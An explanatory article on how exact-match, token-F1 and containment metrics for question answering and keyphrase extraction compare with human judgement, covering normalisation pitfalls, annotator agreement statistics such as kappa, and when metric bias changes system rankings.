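# Exact-match and partial-match metrics compared with human judgement, and how to validate a metric against manual scoring

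## How exact match, partial match and manual scoring work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI systems to compare them. Many benchmarks store a correct answer for each task, and a program compares the system's output with it. Under exact match, the strictest rule, an output earns credit only if it is identical to the stored answer. Under a partial-match rule, it earns credit in proportion to the words or characters it shares with that answer. Both rules stand in for manual scoring, in which people read each output and decide whether it is acceptable. Researchers measure how well a rule does this by scoring the same outputs with the rule and by hand.

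Most of the rules below come from question answering and keyphrase extraction. A question-answering system answers a question in a few words, often copied from a passage. A keyphrase extraction system returns a ranked list of phrases that sum up a document, much like the keywords at the top of a journal article.

### Gold labels and normalisation

A gold label is the stored correct answer, usually supplied by people. One task can have several, which gives a correct output more chances to match. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) holds more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question reserved for evaluation, *SQuAD* (2016) reports at least two additional answers from other crowdworkers, who saw the question and the passage and selected the shortest stretch of text that answered it.

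Before comparing two strings, the program cleans them up, a step called normalisation. The official SQuAD script, which Hugging Face hosts, converts the text to lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. "The Rankine cycle." and "rankine cycle" become the same string. Keyphrase researchers usually add stemming, which cuts words back to a common root, so that "searches" matches "search".

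Each of these steps rests on an assumption about language that can fail. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, used the SQuAD clean-up and found that it turned "vitamin A" into "vitamin" by removing the letter as if it were an English article, so exact match could no longer tell the vitamin from the whole class. Of the 911 gold labels, 67 contained a standalone "a". Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole answer as one word and cannot give partial credit. When *XHotpotQA* (2026) split those languages into characters instead, partial-match scores on the same outputs rose by 22 to 26 points for Chinese and by about 3 points across all languages combined, while exact-match scores barely changed.

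Chat models tend to wrap an answer in a sentence or a page of reasoning, so the scoring program must first extract the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same set of outputs under three extraction rules and got results between 54.59% and 90.37%. This 36-point gap is larger than most differences between competing systems, which is a good reason to follow the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's advice and settle the clean-up before looking at a model's mistakes.

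### Exact match, and F1 over a list

Write $n(\cdot)$ for normalisation, $\hat{y}$ for the output and $G$ for the set of gold labels. Exact match is then

$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n(\hat{y}) = n(g) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and a system's score is the average over all questions, usually as a percentage. The name is not quite stable. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of the models of its day, kept "exact match" for identical raw strings and used "quasi-exact match" for the version with clean-up. Many papers normalise first and write "exact match" anyway.

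A keyphrase system returns a list, and the gold label is a list too, so a single yes or no will not do. Researchers count the phrases that appear in both lists and divide the count in two ways:

$$P = \frac{\text{matched phrases}}{\text{returned phrases}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{matched phrases}}{\text{gold phrases}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of returned phrases that match the gold list, and recall, $R$, is the share of gold phrases that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, and by convention it is 0 when nothing matches. Suppose a system returns ten phrases, the gold list has five, and three match. Precision is 0.3, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.4. This F1 does not mean that 40% of the phrases were right. Any system that returns ten phrases for this document can reach a precision of at most 0.5 and an F1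 of at most 0.67, because there are only five phrases to find. Papers often write F1@10 for the F1 of the ten highest-ranked phrases.

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas (2019), in *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction*, found that most work in their field used precision, recall and F1, very commonly computed by exact matching of phrases. They thought exact matching too strict. It gives zero both to a phrase unrelated to the gold list and to a phrase that differs from a gold phrase by one word.

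### Rules that give partial credit

One remedy is to break the phrases up. Rousseau and Vazirgiannis, in *Main Core Retention on Graph-of-words for Single-Document Keyword Extraction*, had a method that returned single words, while the gold phrases mostly had two words or more. They saw no clear way to penalise a system for returning part of a gold phrase, or more than the phrase, so they split the gold phrases into words and compared words with words. Let $W_G$ be the set of all words in all gold phrases and $W_P$ the set of all words in all returned phrases. Word-set partial match is the F1 that follows from

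$$P = \frac{|W_P \cap W_G|}{|W_P|}, \qquad R = \frac{|W_P \cap W_G|}{|W_G|}$$

The sets do not preserve word order or show which words appeared together. As Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas point out, the rule does not distinguish a well-formed phrase from a jumble of words.

For short answers the usual rule is token F1, a token being roughly a word. The program compares the output with each gold label separately and keeps the best result:

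$$F_1(\hat{y}, G) = \max_{g \in G} \frac{2m_g}{|\hat{y}| + |g|}$$

where $m_g$ is the number of words that the output shares with gold label $g$, and $|\hat{y}|$ and $|g|$ are the two lengths in words after normalisation. This is the same F1 as before in a shorter form. Gold labels are alternatives under this rule, whereas a keyphrase system has to find them all.

The SQuAD paper used both metrics to score human answers. It treated one crowdworker's answer to each question as the system's output and the other answers as gold labels. On the test set, people scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by token F1. Nearly a quarter of the human answers therefore failed exact match, mostly because of inessential words. For example, one worker selected "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Token F1 gives that pair 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67.

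Partial match can still mark down a correct answer. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, describe a question whose gold labels all contain "round trip through all sites in Milan", some with a limit of 10 km added. A model that replies "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores zero under exact match. Under token F1, its best match is the gold label that opens with "a round trip" and includes the limit. The two have 13 and 15 words and share eight, which gives a score of 0.57. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) tested this effect on a small scale on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by replacing correct answers with correct rewordings. The official F1 fell from 100% to 77.2%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 5 to 42 points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

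F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable. The token F1 formula in *LitSeg* (2026) counts a repeated word each time it occurs, while the one in *PiCA* (2026) counts each distinct word once. Against the gold label "New York", the output "New York, New York" scores 0.67 by the first formula and 1 by the second. Sekharan and colleagues also report an "F1", but they compute its precision and recall from the number of whole answers that are right or wrong by exact match, not from shared words. They warn that it is not comparable with the F1 on the SQuAD leaderboard.

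Containment match takes another route and gives credit if a gold label appears anywhere inside the output:

$$C(\hat{y}, G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n(g) \text{ occurs in } n(\hat{y}) \text{ for some } g \in G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Partial match suits systems that answer in sentences. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used it because the models under test rarely produced the short answer alone. The paper also required the gold label to appear as a complete word or phrase. Without this requirement, the gold label "Iran" would match the output "Tirana". Whole-word matching can still give credit to wrong answers. In an example from *Not One Belief* (2026), the output "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" earns credit when the gold label is "Edward Hopper".

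Containment metrics differ even more when there are several gold labels. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) scored the share of gold labels that occur in the output and called this exact match. In its example, the gold labels are "Pacific Ocean", "Gulf of California" and "Sea of Cortez", and an output with the first two scores 2/3. The Sea of Cortez is another name for the Gulf of California, so the output loses a third of the credit for omitting a synonym. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) applied a variant called subspan exact match to lists, and gave credit only when every gold answer was present.

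N-gram overlap counts shared runs of *n* consecutive words and is the basis of the machine translation metric BLEU and the summarisation metric ROUGE. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. *EffGen* (2026) accepts a short answer within two edits of the gold label, which allows for a misspelt name but would also accept 1916 when the correct answer is 1918.

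### One example under each rule

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas illustrate the problem with exact match using an article from the Krapivin dataset, a collection of computer-science papers. The article's gold phrases include "approximate search" and "similarity search". A system returns "approximate similarity search", which occurs in the text and which they consider a correct keyphrase.

If those two gold phrases are the whole gold list, exact match gives 0 because the returned phrase is identical to neither. For word-set F1, the gold list and the returned phrase contain the same set of words ("approximate", "similarity" and "search"), so precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

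If the system returns only "search", precision is 1 because that word is among the gold words. Recall is 1/3 because it covers one of the three gold words, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 1/3 divided by 4/3, which is 0.5. The system gets half marks even though "search" would fit thousands of computer-science papers and a reader learns almost nothing about this one from it.

| Rule | "approximate similarity search" | "search" |
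|---|---|---|
| Exact match (F1 over phrases) | 0 | 0 |
| Word-set F1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Token F1, best gold phrase | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Containment, gold phrase inside output | 1 | 0 |
| Containment in either direction | 1 | 1 |
| A reader | accepts | rejects |

Exact match correctly rejects the poor phrase but also rejects the good one. Word-set F1 scores the good phrase correctly but gives the poor one too much credit. Containment matches the reader's judgement on both, partly by luck, because "similarity search" appears unbroken inside the longer phrase. If the program also accepts an output that lies inside a gold label, as the matcher in *Not One Belief* does, "search" gets full credit.

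### Manual scoring

In manual scoring, readers answer a set question about a sample of outputs, and their answers are converted into a score. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas drew 50 full-text articles at random from the Krapivin dataset and took the ten highest-ranked phrases from each of two extraction methods. Both researchers read each article in full, concentrating on the abstract and introduction when the subject was outside their expertise, and decided whether each phrase was relevant to the article. This required up to 1,000 decisions from each of them. A phrase counted as correct only if both judged it relevant. They then calculated F1@10 from these decisions instead of string matches, which gave each method a manual score for every article on the same scale as its exact-match and partial-match scores.

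The readers in this procedure judged each phrase against the article rather than by its resemblance to a gold phrase. They could therefore accept a phrase that the article's authors never thought of, which no string comparison with the gold list would allow.

The arithmetic is simpler for short answers. If readers accept 150 of 200 outputs, the manual score is 0.75. Researchers differ in how they combine the readers' judgements. In *H2HMem*, a benchmark of memory for conversations, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two people independently annotate 200 randomly chosen outputs. In *Not One Belief*, two people labelled a blind sample of 300 and settled their disagreements by discussion. When both readers must accept an output, the manual score can't be higher than the stricter reader's own score, whereas discussion can move it either way. Human scores therefore have limited reliability, and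 a metric cannot sensibly be held to a finer standard than that.

### Why researchers use automatic rules at all

The most obvious reason to score outputs automatically is that manual scoring takes so much time and money. Sekharan and colleagues tested eight model configurations on 10,000 questions each, for a total of 80,000 outputs. A script can compare that many outputs with the reference answers in seconds. The crowdworkers who supplied SQuAD's extra answers were paid $9 an hour, and their recommended pace was five questions in two minutes. At that pace and wage, one person would need about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks, to judge the outputs, at a cost of $4,800, and would have to start again whenever somebody changed a prompt. Keyphrases take longer to judge because the reader has to know the article.

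Raschka describes exact-match checks as reproducible, inexpensive and easy to audit, but brittle once a correct answer can take many forms. Exact match is hard to improve on for labels such as "positive" and "negative", which have only one form, but it is brittle for explanations, which can be worded in many ways.

These rules are still in everyday use. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has built-in functions for exact match, token F1 and containment. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes them alongside functions that use another language model to grade the output. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, users can also load human ratings from a file and attach them to the outputs, so that every item has both a metric score and a manual score.

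### Items, systems and three questions about agreement

An item is a single output, or a single document with its list of phrases. Evaluators usually score each item separately, then average the scores to get one number per system. They can therefore compare the metric with human judgement at item level, using the individual scores, or at system level, using the averages. The two comparisons can give very different results. In this invented example, two systems answer three questions each. The first number is token F1, and the second is the reader's decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject.

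| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | System average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 / 0 | 0.4 / 1 | 0.6 / 1 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| System B | 0.5 / 1 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.30 / 0.33 |

The metric looks excellent at system level, where it ranks A above B, as the reader does, and its averages are within 0.07 of the manual ones. It is poor at item level, where the reader rejects the output with the highest F1, and F1 typically differs from the manual score by 0.45. The averages are close because the item-level errors cancel out. The metric is therefore adequate for choosing between A and B, but not for identifying system A's wrong answers.

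"Agreement" between a metric and manual scoring can mean several things. The metric may put items or systems in the same order as people do. Its scores may have the same distribution as the manual scores, with a similar centre and spread. Or its scores may equal the manual scores, item by item or system by system. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas used a separate statistic for each kind of agreement.

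A metric can match manual scoring in one respect and fail in another. A metric that always reads 0.2 below the manual score ranks the articles correctly but gets every value wrong. Randomly shuffling the manual scores of 50 articles among those articles would leave the distribution unchanged, but an article's new score would give no information about that article.

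## What a human score measures and how reliable it is

The manual score depends on what researchers ask the readers and which readers they choose, even though all three kinds of agreement are measured as if it were fixed.

### Meaning, fact and relevance

Researchers may ask a reader whether an output means the same as the gold label, whether it is factually correct, or whether it is relevant to the document. These judgements often agree, but they can differ. Suppose a benchmark pairs a 2003 magazine article about Pluto with the question "Which is the smallest planet?" and the gold label "Pluto". If a system answers "Pluto", the output means the same as the gold label and is relevant to the article, but it is wrong, because astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet in 2006 and the smallest planet is now Mercury. The output "Mercury" would be correct, but it would not mean the same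 as the gold label, and it would not be relevant to the article if the article never mentions Mercury.

Exact match accepts "Pluto" and rejects "Mercury" because the reference answer is "Pluto". It agrees with human raters who judge whether each output means the same as the reference, but disagrees on both outputs with raters who judge whether the answer is factually correct. A figure for "agreement with humans" therefore means little unless we know what the humans were asked to judge.

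The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), whose assessors have judged short answers as well as search results. According to NIST's *Human Judgments*, the assessors marked each answer as correct, unsupported or incorrect. Systems had to name a document with each answer, and a right answer was "unsupported" if its document did not back it up. The answer also had to fit the assessor's interpretation of the question. NIST's example is the location of the Taj Mahal, which is Agra unless the questioner meant the casino in Atlantic City.

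An annotator who sees the gold label first may compare wordings instead of checking facts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) guarded against this kind of influence when they checked the automatic grading of their benchmark of business-school cases. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators wrote their own marking schemes and graded the responses before they saw any automatic scheme or score. Scores also depend on the pass mark. Under the benchmark's automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% when each satisfied criterion earned credit, and 49.6% when a response had to satisfy all of them.

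Even a careful assessor is partly guessing. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, points out that an assessor who calls a document relevant is predicting that it would go into a hypothetical report. One could also treat a system's output as the truth and score the assessor against it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

Two readers can differ even when they answer the same question, so researchers often have both score the same outputs and report how often they agree. Percent agreement is the share of the $N$ outputs on which they give the same verdict:

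$$p_o = \frac{\text{both accept} + \text{both reject}}{N}$$

Readers who gave their verdicts at random would still agree on some outputs. Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both correct for this with the formula

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The two statistics differ in how they estimate $p_e$. If reader A accepts a share $a$ of the outputs and reader B a share $b$, the estimates are

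$$p_e^{\kappa} = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad p_e^{\pi} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \quad \text{with } q = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Kappa uses each reader's own acceptance rate, while pi assigns both readers the average rate. Pi equals kappa when the rates are the same and is lower when they differ.

In this invented case, a good system gives 200 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 186 | 10 | 196 |
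| A rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

The readers agree on 188 of the 200 outputs, or 94%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.98 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.9224, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9224) / (1 − 0.9224), or 0.23. Pi uses the average acceptance rate, 96%, for both readers, which raises the chance agreement to 0.9232 and makes pi 0.22.

Both values are low because nearly all the outputs are correct. At least one reader rejected 14 outputs, but both rejected only two of those. Suppose the system had been right about half the time, and both readers had accepted 94 outputs and rejected another 94, while each reader alone had accepted six of the other 12. Percent agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

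With a kappa of 0.23, the manual scores are still useful for estimating the system's average, which the readers put at 0.98 and 0.94, but the individual verdicts are too unreliable to identify the wrong answers. Percent agreement is just as misleading when a metric replaces one of the readers. A program that marks every output right would agree with A on 98% of outputs, more often than B does, but its kappa would be 0.

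Real assessors show the same pattern. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight retrieval researchers re-judge passages from a heavily used 2019 search benchmark, with two researchers for each query. One pair gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 89% of passages, with a kappa of 0.47. On the benchmark's original four-grade scale, which gives assessors more ways to differ, the pair agreed on 63% and kappa fell to 0.27.

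Much of the disagreement came from assessors interpreting a query differently. For "is cdg airport in main paris", two assessors wanted distances or travel times for the top grades. One gave partial credit to passages about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least the airport's position relative to Paris. Together with the original assessor, they reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Scott's pi for more than two assessors) of only 0.08.

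### How far a metric can agree with people

A metric gives one verdict per output, so when two readers disagree about an output, it can match only one of them. Its average agreement with the two readers therefore cannot exceed $1 - d/2$, where $d$ is the share of outputs on which they disagree. In the invented example, $d$ is 6%, so even a perfect metric could average at most 97% agreement.

Researchers often have three readers label each item and compare the metric with the majority label. The vote corrects for a mistake by one reader, and a metric can in principle match every majority label. A metric can therefore agree with the majority more often than the readers agree with each other.

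*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of its automatic scorer against three human annotators on 200 model responses. The scorer agreed with the majority human label on 95.33% of responses, while pairs of annotators agreed on 91.90% and all three agreed on 87.76%. The scorer used rules for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and a vote of three model graders for freer answers, so these figures aren't evidence for string matching, but the same comparison can be made for any metric.

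The fair comparison is between the scorer and one annotator, with both measured against the majority. Each annotator matches the majority when all three agree, and two of the three match it when they split two to one. On average, an annotator therefore matched the majority on 0.8776 + 0.1224 × 2/3, or 95.9% of responses, slightly more than the scorer did, although the program at first appears to have beaten the people.

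That figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. If the annotators err independently and equally often, pairwise agreement of 91.9% implies an error rate of about 4.2% each. A fourth annotator with the same error rate would then match the majority on about 95.3% of responses, almost exactly as often as the scorer did.

The assumption of independence matters. Suppose the annotators always agree on clear responses and toss a coin on the rest. Pairwise agreement would still be 91.9% if about 16% of responses were unclear, but the majority label on those responses would also be random, so no metric could match more than 91.9% of the labels on average. The scorer's higher figure is evidence against this extreme case, although a sample of 200 leaves an uncertainty of about three points either way.

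Disagreement between people also limits the scores that systems can reach. Retrieval researchers measure this limit as the SQuAD paper did, by scoring one person's choices against another's. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports precision of 0.649 and recall of 0.646 on average, close to the 65% precision at 65% recall that Ellen Voorhees of NIST had found for TREC assessors. Parry and colleagues made a ranking from their new assessors' average grades, and it scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure of the top ten search results that runs from 0 to 1. The leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might have learnt the original assessors' preferences rather than become better at search. Soboroff argues that no system can outperform the answer key, because it loses credit wherever it improves on the key.

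### When the gold labels change

Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas tested how much a score depends on who supplies the gold labels. They took two collections of computer-science papers, SemEval and NUS, for which both the authors and other readers had listed keyphrases, and applied ten extraction methods to 243 and 150 papers respectively. The output of each method stayed the same while the gold list changed. It held the authors' phrases, the readers' phrases, their union (every phrase that either group chose) or their intersection (only phrases that both chose). These are the exact-match F1@10 scores for three of the methods:

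| Method and collection | Authors | Readers | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KP-Miner, SemEval | 0.168 | 0.173 | 0.208 | 0.124 |
| KP-Miner, NUS | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.274 | 0.157 |
| MultipartiteRank, SemEval | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.091 |
| MultipartiteRank, NUS | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.122 |
| PositionRank, SemEval | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.081 |
| PositionRank, NUS | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.103 |

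All ten methods scored highest when the gold list was the union of the two groups' lists. KP-Miner, which ranks phrases by statistics such as frequency and position, scored 68% higher on SemEval with the union than with the intersection. Few phrases are in both groups' lists, so the intersection is short, and a longer gold list gives the ten returned phrases more chances to match.

The order of the methods changed much less. KP-Miner came first and SingleRank came last with every gold list on both collections, and only methods between them changed places. MultipartiteRank and PositionRank both rank phrases by their connections in a graph of the text. MultipartiteRank scored higher than PositionRank against the readers' phrases, but the order reversed against the authors' phrases. The gaps are small, from 0.005 to 0.019, but the same reversal on both collections suggests that authors and readers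 prefer different phrases. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas note that authors also use keyphrases to promote their work, for instance by tying it to research trends.

Retrieval researchers had faced the same problem two decades earlier. Voorhees (1998) tested whether changing the assessor would change the ranking of search systems. NIST's *Experiment 1* lists three independent sets of judgements for the search topics of the fourth TREC, made by a total of 14 assessors. Agreement was poor. Two assessors both chose only about 40% of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant.

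Voorhees then ranked the systems under different combinations of these judgements and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. NIST's *Consistency* gives the mean tau as 0.938, while Parry and colleagues list 0.890 for the study. On those figures, only 3% to 6% of system pairs changed order between rankings.

The result also held for short answers. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question. Yet when systems were ranked using one assessor's judgements at a time, the rankings correlated with each other at a mean tau of 0.963, according to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*.

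A change of judges can shift every system's score and leave the order of the systems almost intact. This is how the choice of judges can seem to matter in the keyphrase experiment and hardly matter in the retrieval experiments. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, accepts that absolute scores change with the assessor and defends only the comparisons between systems. The keyphrase rankings were fairly stable too. On SemEval, 43 of the 45 pairs of methods were in the same order with the authors' phrases as with the readers' phrases, which gives a tau of 0.91. On NUS, 41 were, which gives a tau of 0.82.

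Averaging accounts for much of this stability. On a single paper, authors and readers may choose quite different phrases, so a method can do well by one list and badly by the other. When papers are ranked by KP-Miner's score, the orders from the two lists are only weakly correlated (0.28 on SemEval and 0.20 on NUS). Over 150 or more papers, most of these differences even out, and changing the list mainly raises or lowers all the methods' scores together. The source of the gold labels therefore matters less for finding the best extraction method than for measuring how good it is or how well it did on a particular paper.

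Rankings are less reliable for systems that score close together and for systems whose style suits one group of judges. Parry and colleagues found a tau of 0.897 between the rankings from old and new judgements, so the overall order held up. The rankers that used large language models, or had learnt from them, changed position the most, and some fell sharply. One possible reason is that years of development on the same benchmark have fitted newer systems to the original assessors' opinions.

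Stability also requires judges to assess relevance rather than label documents at random. In a 2001 experiment, Soboroff and two colleagues labelled a random selection of the documents the systems had found as relevant. Under these labels, the best systems looked like the worst.

### Leaving out the outputs that divide readers

Some studies, including one of speech transcripts, keep only the outputs on which all readers agree. This removes slips of attention and questions that have no single right verdict, like the one about the Taj Mahal. It makes little sense to penalise a metric for those.

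Readers also disagree about borderline outputs, such as an incomplete answer or a slightly too broad phrase, where the choice between a strict and a lenient metric matters most. In the invented example of 200 answers, discarding the 12 outputs the readers disagreed on raises both percent agreement and kappa to 1, because only outputs they agreed on remain. It also removes ten of the 12 outputs that B rejected. A program that marks everything right would then agree with the remaining labels on 186 of 188 outputs, or 98.9%.

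Discarding split responses, those on which the raters disagreed, could hide a scorer's errors. Liu and colleagues kept these responses, which made up about 12% of their sample, and their scorer contradicted the majority on 4.67% of all responses. If all those errors fell on split responses, the scorer would agree perfectly with the raters on the unanimous responses but match the majority on only 62% of the split ones. Discarding split responses can also distort a comparison between two systems if one produces more borderline outputs than the other.

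Intersecting two gold lists has a similar effect, since it keeps only the phrases both groups chose. Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas advise against it because the few phrases left may not cover all of a paper's topics.

Researchers can instead keep the disagreement in the score. In one of their analyses, Parry and colleagues averaged the assessors' grades, so a passage graded 1 and 2 counted as 1.5. With yes-or-no verdicts, an output's score can be the share of readers who accepted it. Each split output in the invented case would then count as 0.5, and the manual score would be 0.96, halfway between the two readers' own scores. Researchers who discard split outputs can at least report how many they removed and how well the metric agreed with the majority, or with each reader, before removing them.

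## False rejections and false acceptances, and when they change a ranking

A metric can disagree with people in two ways. In a false rejection, people accept an output and the metric marks it wrong, as exact match does with "Mozart" when the gold label is "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart". In a false acceptance, people reject an output and the metric marks it right. False rejections lower a system's score and false acceptances raise it. Whether these errors also put systems in the wrong order depends on how evenly they are spread across the systems.

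### The two-by-two table

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, collected enough paired verdicts to count both kinds of error. They put questions to five systems of the time and judged by hand whether each answer was correct according to the gold labels. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. One system, DPR+FiD, retrieves passages and returns a few words, so they scored it by exact match. The other four were language models that answer in sentences, and for these they used containment match. These are the results for about 15,000 answers to Natural Questions, as percentages of all answers:

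| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric marks right | 57.5 | 1.1 (false acceptances) | 58.6 |
| Metric marks wrong | 14.7 (false rejections) | 26.8 | 41.5 |
| Total | 72.2 | 27.9 | 100.1 |

The metric's score is 58.6% and the manual score is 72.2%. The bias, −13.6 points, is the share of false acceptances minus the share of false rejections.

Two rates describe the metric more fully. Let $t$ be the share of acceptable outputs that the metric marks as correct, and $f$ the share of unacceptable outputs that it marks as correct. Here $t$ is 57.5/72.2, or 0.80, and $f$ is 1.1/27.9, or 0.04. Machine-learning papers usually call $t$ the metric's recall.

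A metric can agree with human judges more often than its competitors and still be useless. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)*, assembled 504 hard cases from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, half of them correct according to expert judges. Exact match rejected every answer, so both $t$ and $f$ were 0, and it would have given any system a score of 0. Yet it agreed with the experts 50% of the time, more often than any other metric in the comparison.

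Partial-match scores need a pass mark before they can go into a two-by-two table. On 1,688 answers to reading-comprehension questions, Li and colleagues found that token F1 agreed with people 82% of the time with a pass mark of 0.3, 96% with 0.5 and 94% with 0.7. One can instead keep the fractional scores and define $t$ as the average credit for acceptable outputs and $f$ as the average credit for unacceptable ones.

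### Is exact match a lower bound?

Researchers often treat an exact-match score as a lower bound on the manual score, meaning that the system is at least this good. The argument has two premises:

1. People accept every output that matches a gold label.
2. People also accept some outputs that match no gold label.

If exact match rejects some correct answers (false rejections) but accepts no wrong ones (false acceptances), its score must be below the manual score. It is safe to assume some false rejections on almost any benchmark with free-text answers. Assuming no false acceptances is less safe than it looks, but the exact-match score will still be lower as long as false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

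Exact match can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones when the gold label is wrong. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about current Australian clinical rules and required every field of an answer to match the key. One question asks for the minimum duration of preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager after an episode of acute rheumatic fever. The key, taken from a 2017 review, was ten years or until age 21, but the national guideline had replaced ten years with five in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current rule and got no credit, while eight gave the old one and got full credit.

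When Epstein corrected the key, 18 models gained about 0.7 points each and the eight with outdated knowledge lost as much. (The nineteenth had given the right figure but also declined to answer.) Exact match had scored the 28 models too low on average on this question, at 29% instead of 64%, but had scored those eight too high. So a score can be a lower bound on average without being one for each system, and a wrong gold label favours the systems that make the same mistake.

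Premise 1 also depends on what the readers judge. Wang and colleagues removed badly formed gold labels but kept factually wrong ones, and judged answers against them. For example, the gold label for whether *Star Wars* was a book or a film first is "film", although the novel came out about six months earlier. Under these instructions, people accepted 99.6% of DPR+FiD's exact matches on Natural Questions and all of them on TriviaQA. Readers who checked the facts would have rejected "film", so these figures show that people accept matches as equivalent to the gold label, but not that the matches are true.

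The premise is even weaker when readers judge relevance, as Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas did for keyphrases, because a reader could reject a phrase that an author had listed mainly to promote the paper. The exact-match score will usually still be lower than the manual score, since readers accept many phrases that the authors left out, but this isn't guaranteed for any particular article.

Some researchers extend the lower-bound claim to looser rules, where it has less support. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) ran a small open model on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues and scored it at 67.0%, which they call a conservative lower bound. Their rule accepts both exact matches and approximate ones, based on the words shared by the output and the gold label. In the usual implementation of such a rule, "West Virginia" passes for "Virginia" because it contains every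 word of the gold label. They mention that a model grader recovers another 3% to 5% in a rescue pass, but this pass can find only false rejections. To defend the lower bound, they would need to check a sample of the accepted answers.

### Containment match and the opposite error

Containment match avoids many false rejections because the gold label can appear anywhere in a sentence. It typically errs by accepting a response that mentions the gold label without giving it as the answer, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold label is "Edward Hopper". Such errors mean that a containment score is not necessarily a lower bound on accuracy.

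How often this happens depends on whether a system has a reason to mention the gold label. It rarely did in the data of Wang and colleagues, where containment made far more false rejections than false acceptances. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports a hand check of 200 randomly chosen short answers in which substring matching was right every time. The models followed an instruction to answer briefly and gave only a name or a place, with no negations. (Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.)

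*Not One Belief* reports much worse results. The researcher took questions that a model had answered wrongly twice, supplied the correct answer in the next message, and measured how often the model adopted it. A model could therefore repeat the correct answer while disagreeing with it. Mistral-7B tends to restate what the user said inside a longer sentence, sometimes to reject it. On 139 questions, containment match put Mistral-7B's adoption rate at 72% when the user stated the answer and 71% when the user presented it as a retrieved note. A language model that read the full replies put the rates at 55% and 25%.

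If containment missed no genuine adoptions, $f$ was 0.38 for the plain statement and 0.61 for the note. The exact figures are uncertain because the reader was a model, but the difference is large. Containment made the two messages look equally persuasive, but one worked about twice as often as the other.

### When a biased metric keeps the right order

Let $p$ be a system's manual score, the share of its outputs that people accept. The metric marks right a share $t$ of those outputs and a share $f$ of the rest, so the system's observed score is

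$$s = tp + f(1 - p) = f + (t - f)p$$

Suppose that $t$ and $f$ are the same for every system. The observed score is then a straight-line function of the manual score. If $t$ is greater than $f$, the line slopes upwards and a system with a higher manual score always gets a higher observed score. For systems A and B,

$$s_A - s_B = (t - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

The bias can be large without changing the ranking. With $t = 0.80$ and $f = 0.04$, a 10-point gap between two manual scores shrinks to 7.6 points, which is harder to distinguish from sampling noise but has the same sign. The same formula holds for partial match if $t$ and $f$ are average credits.

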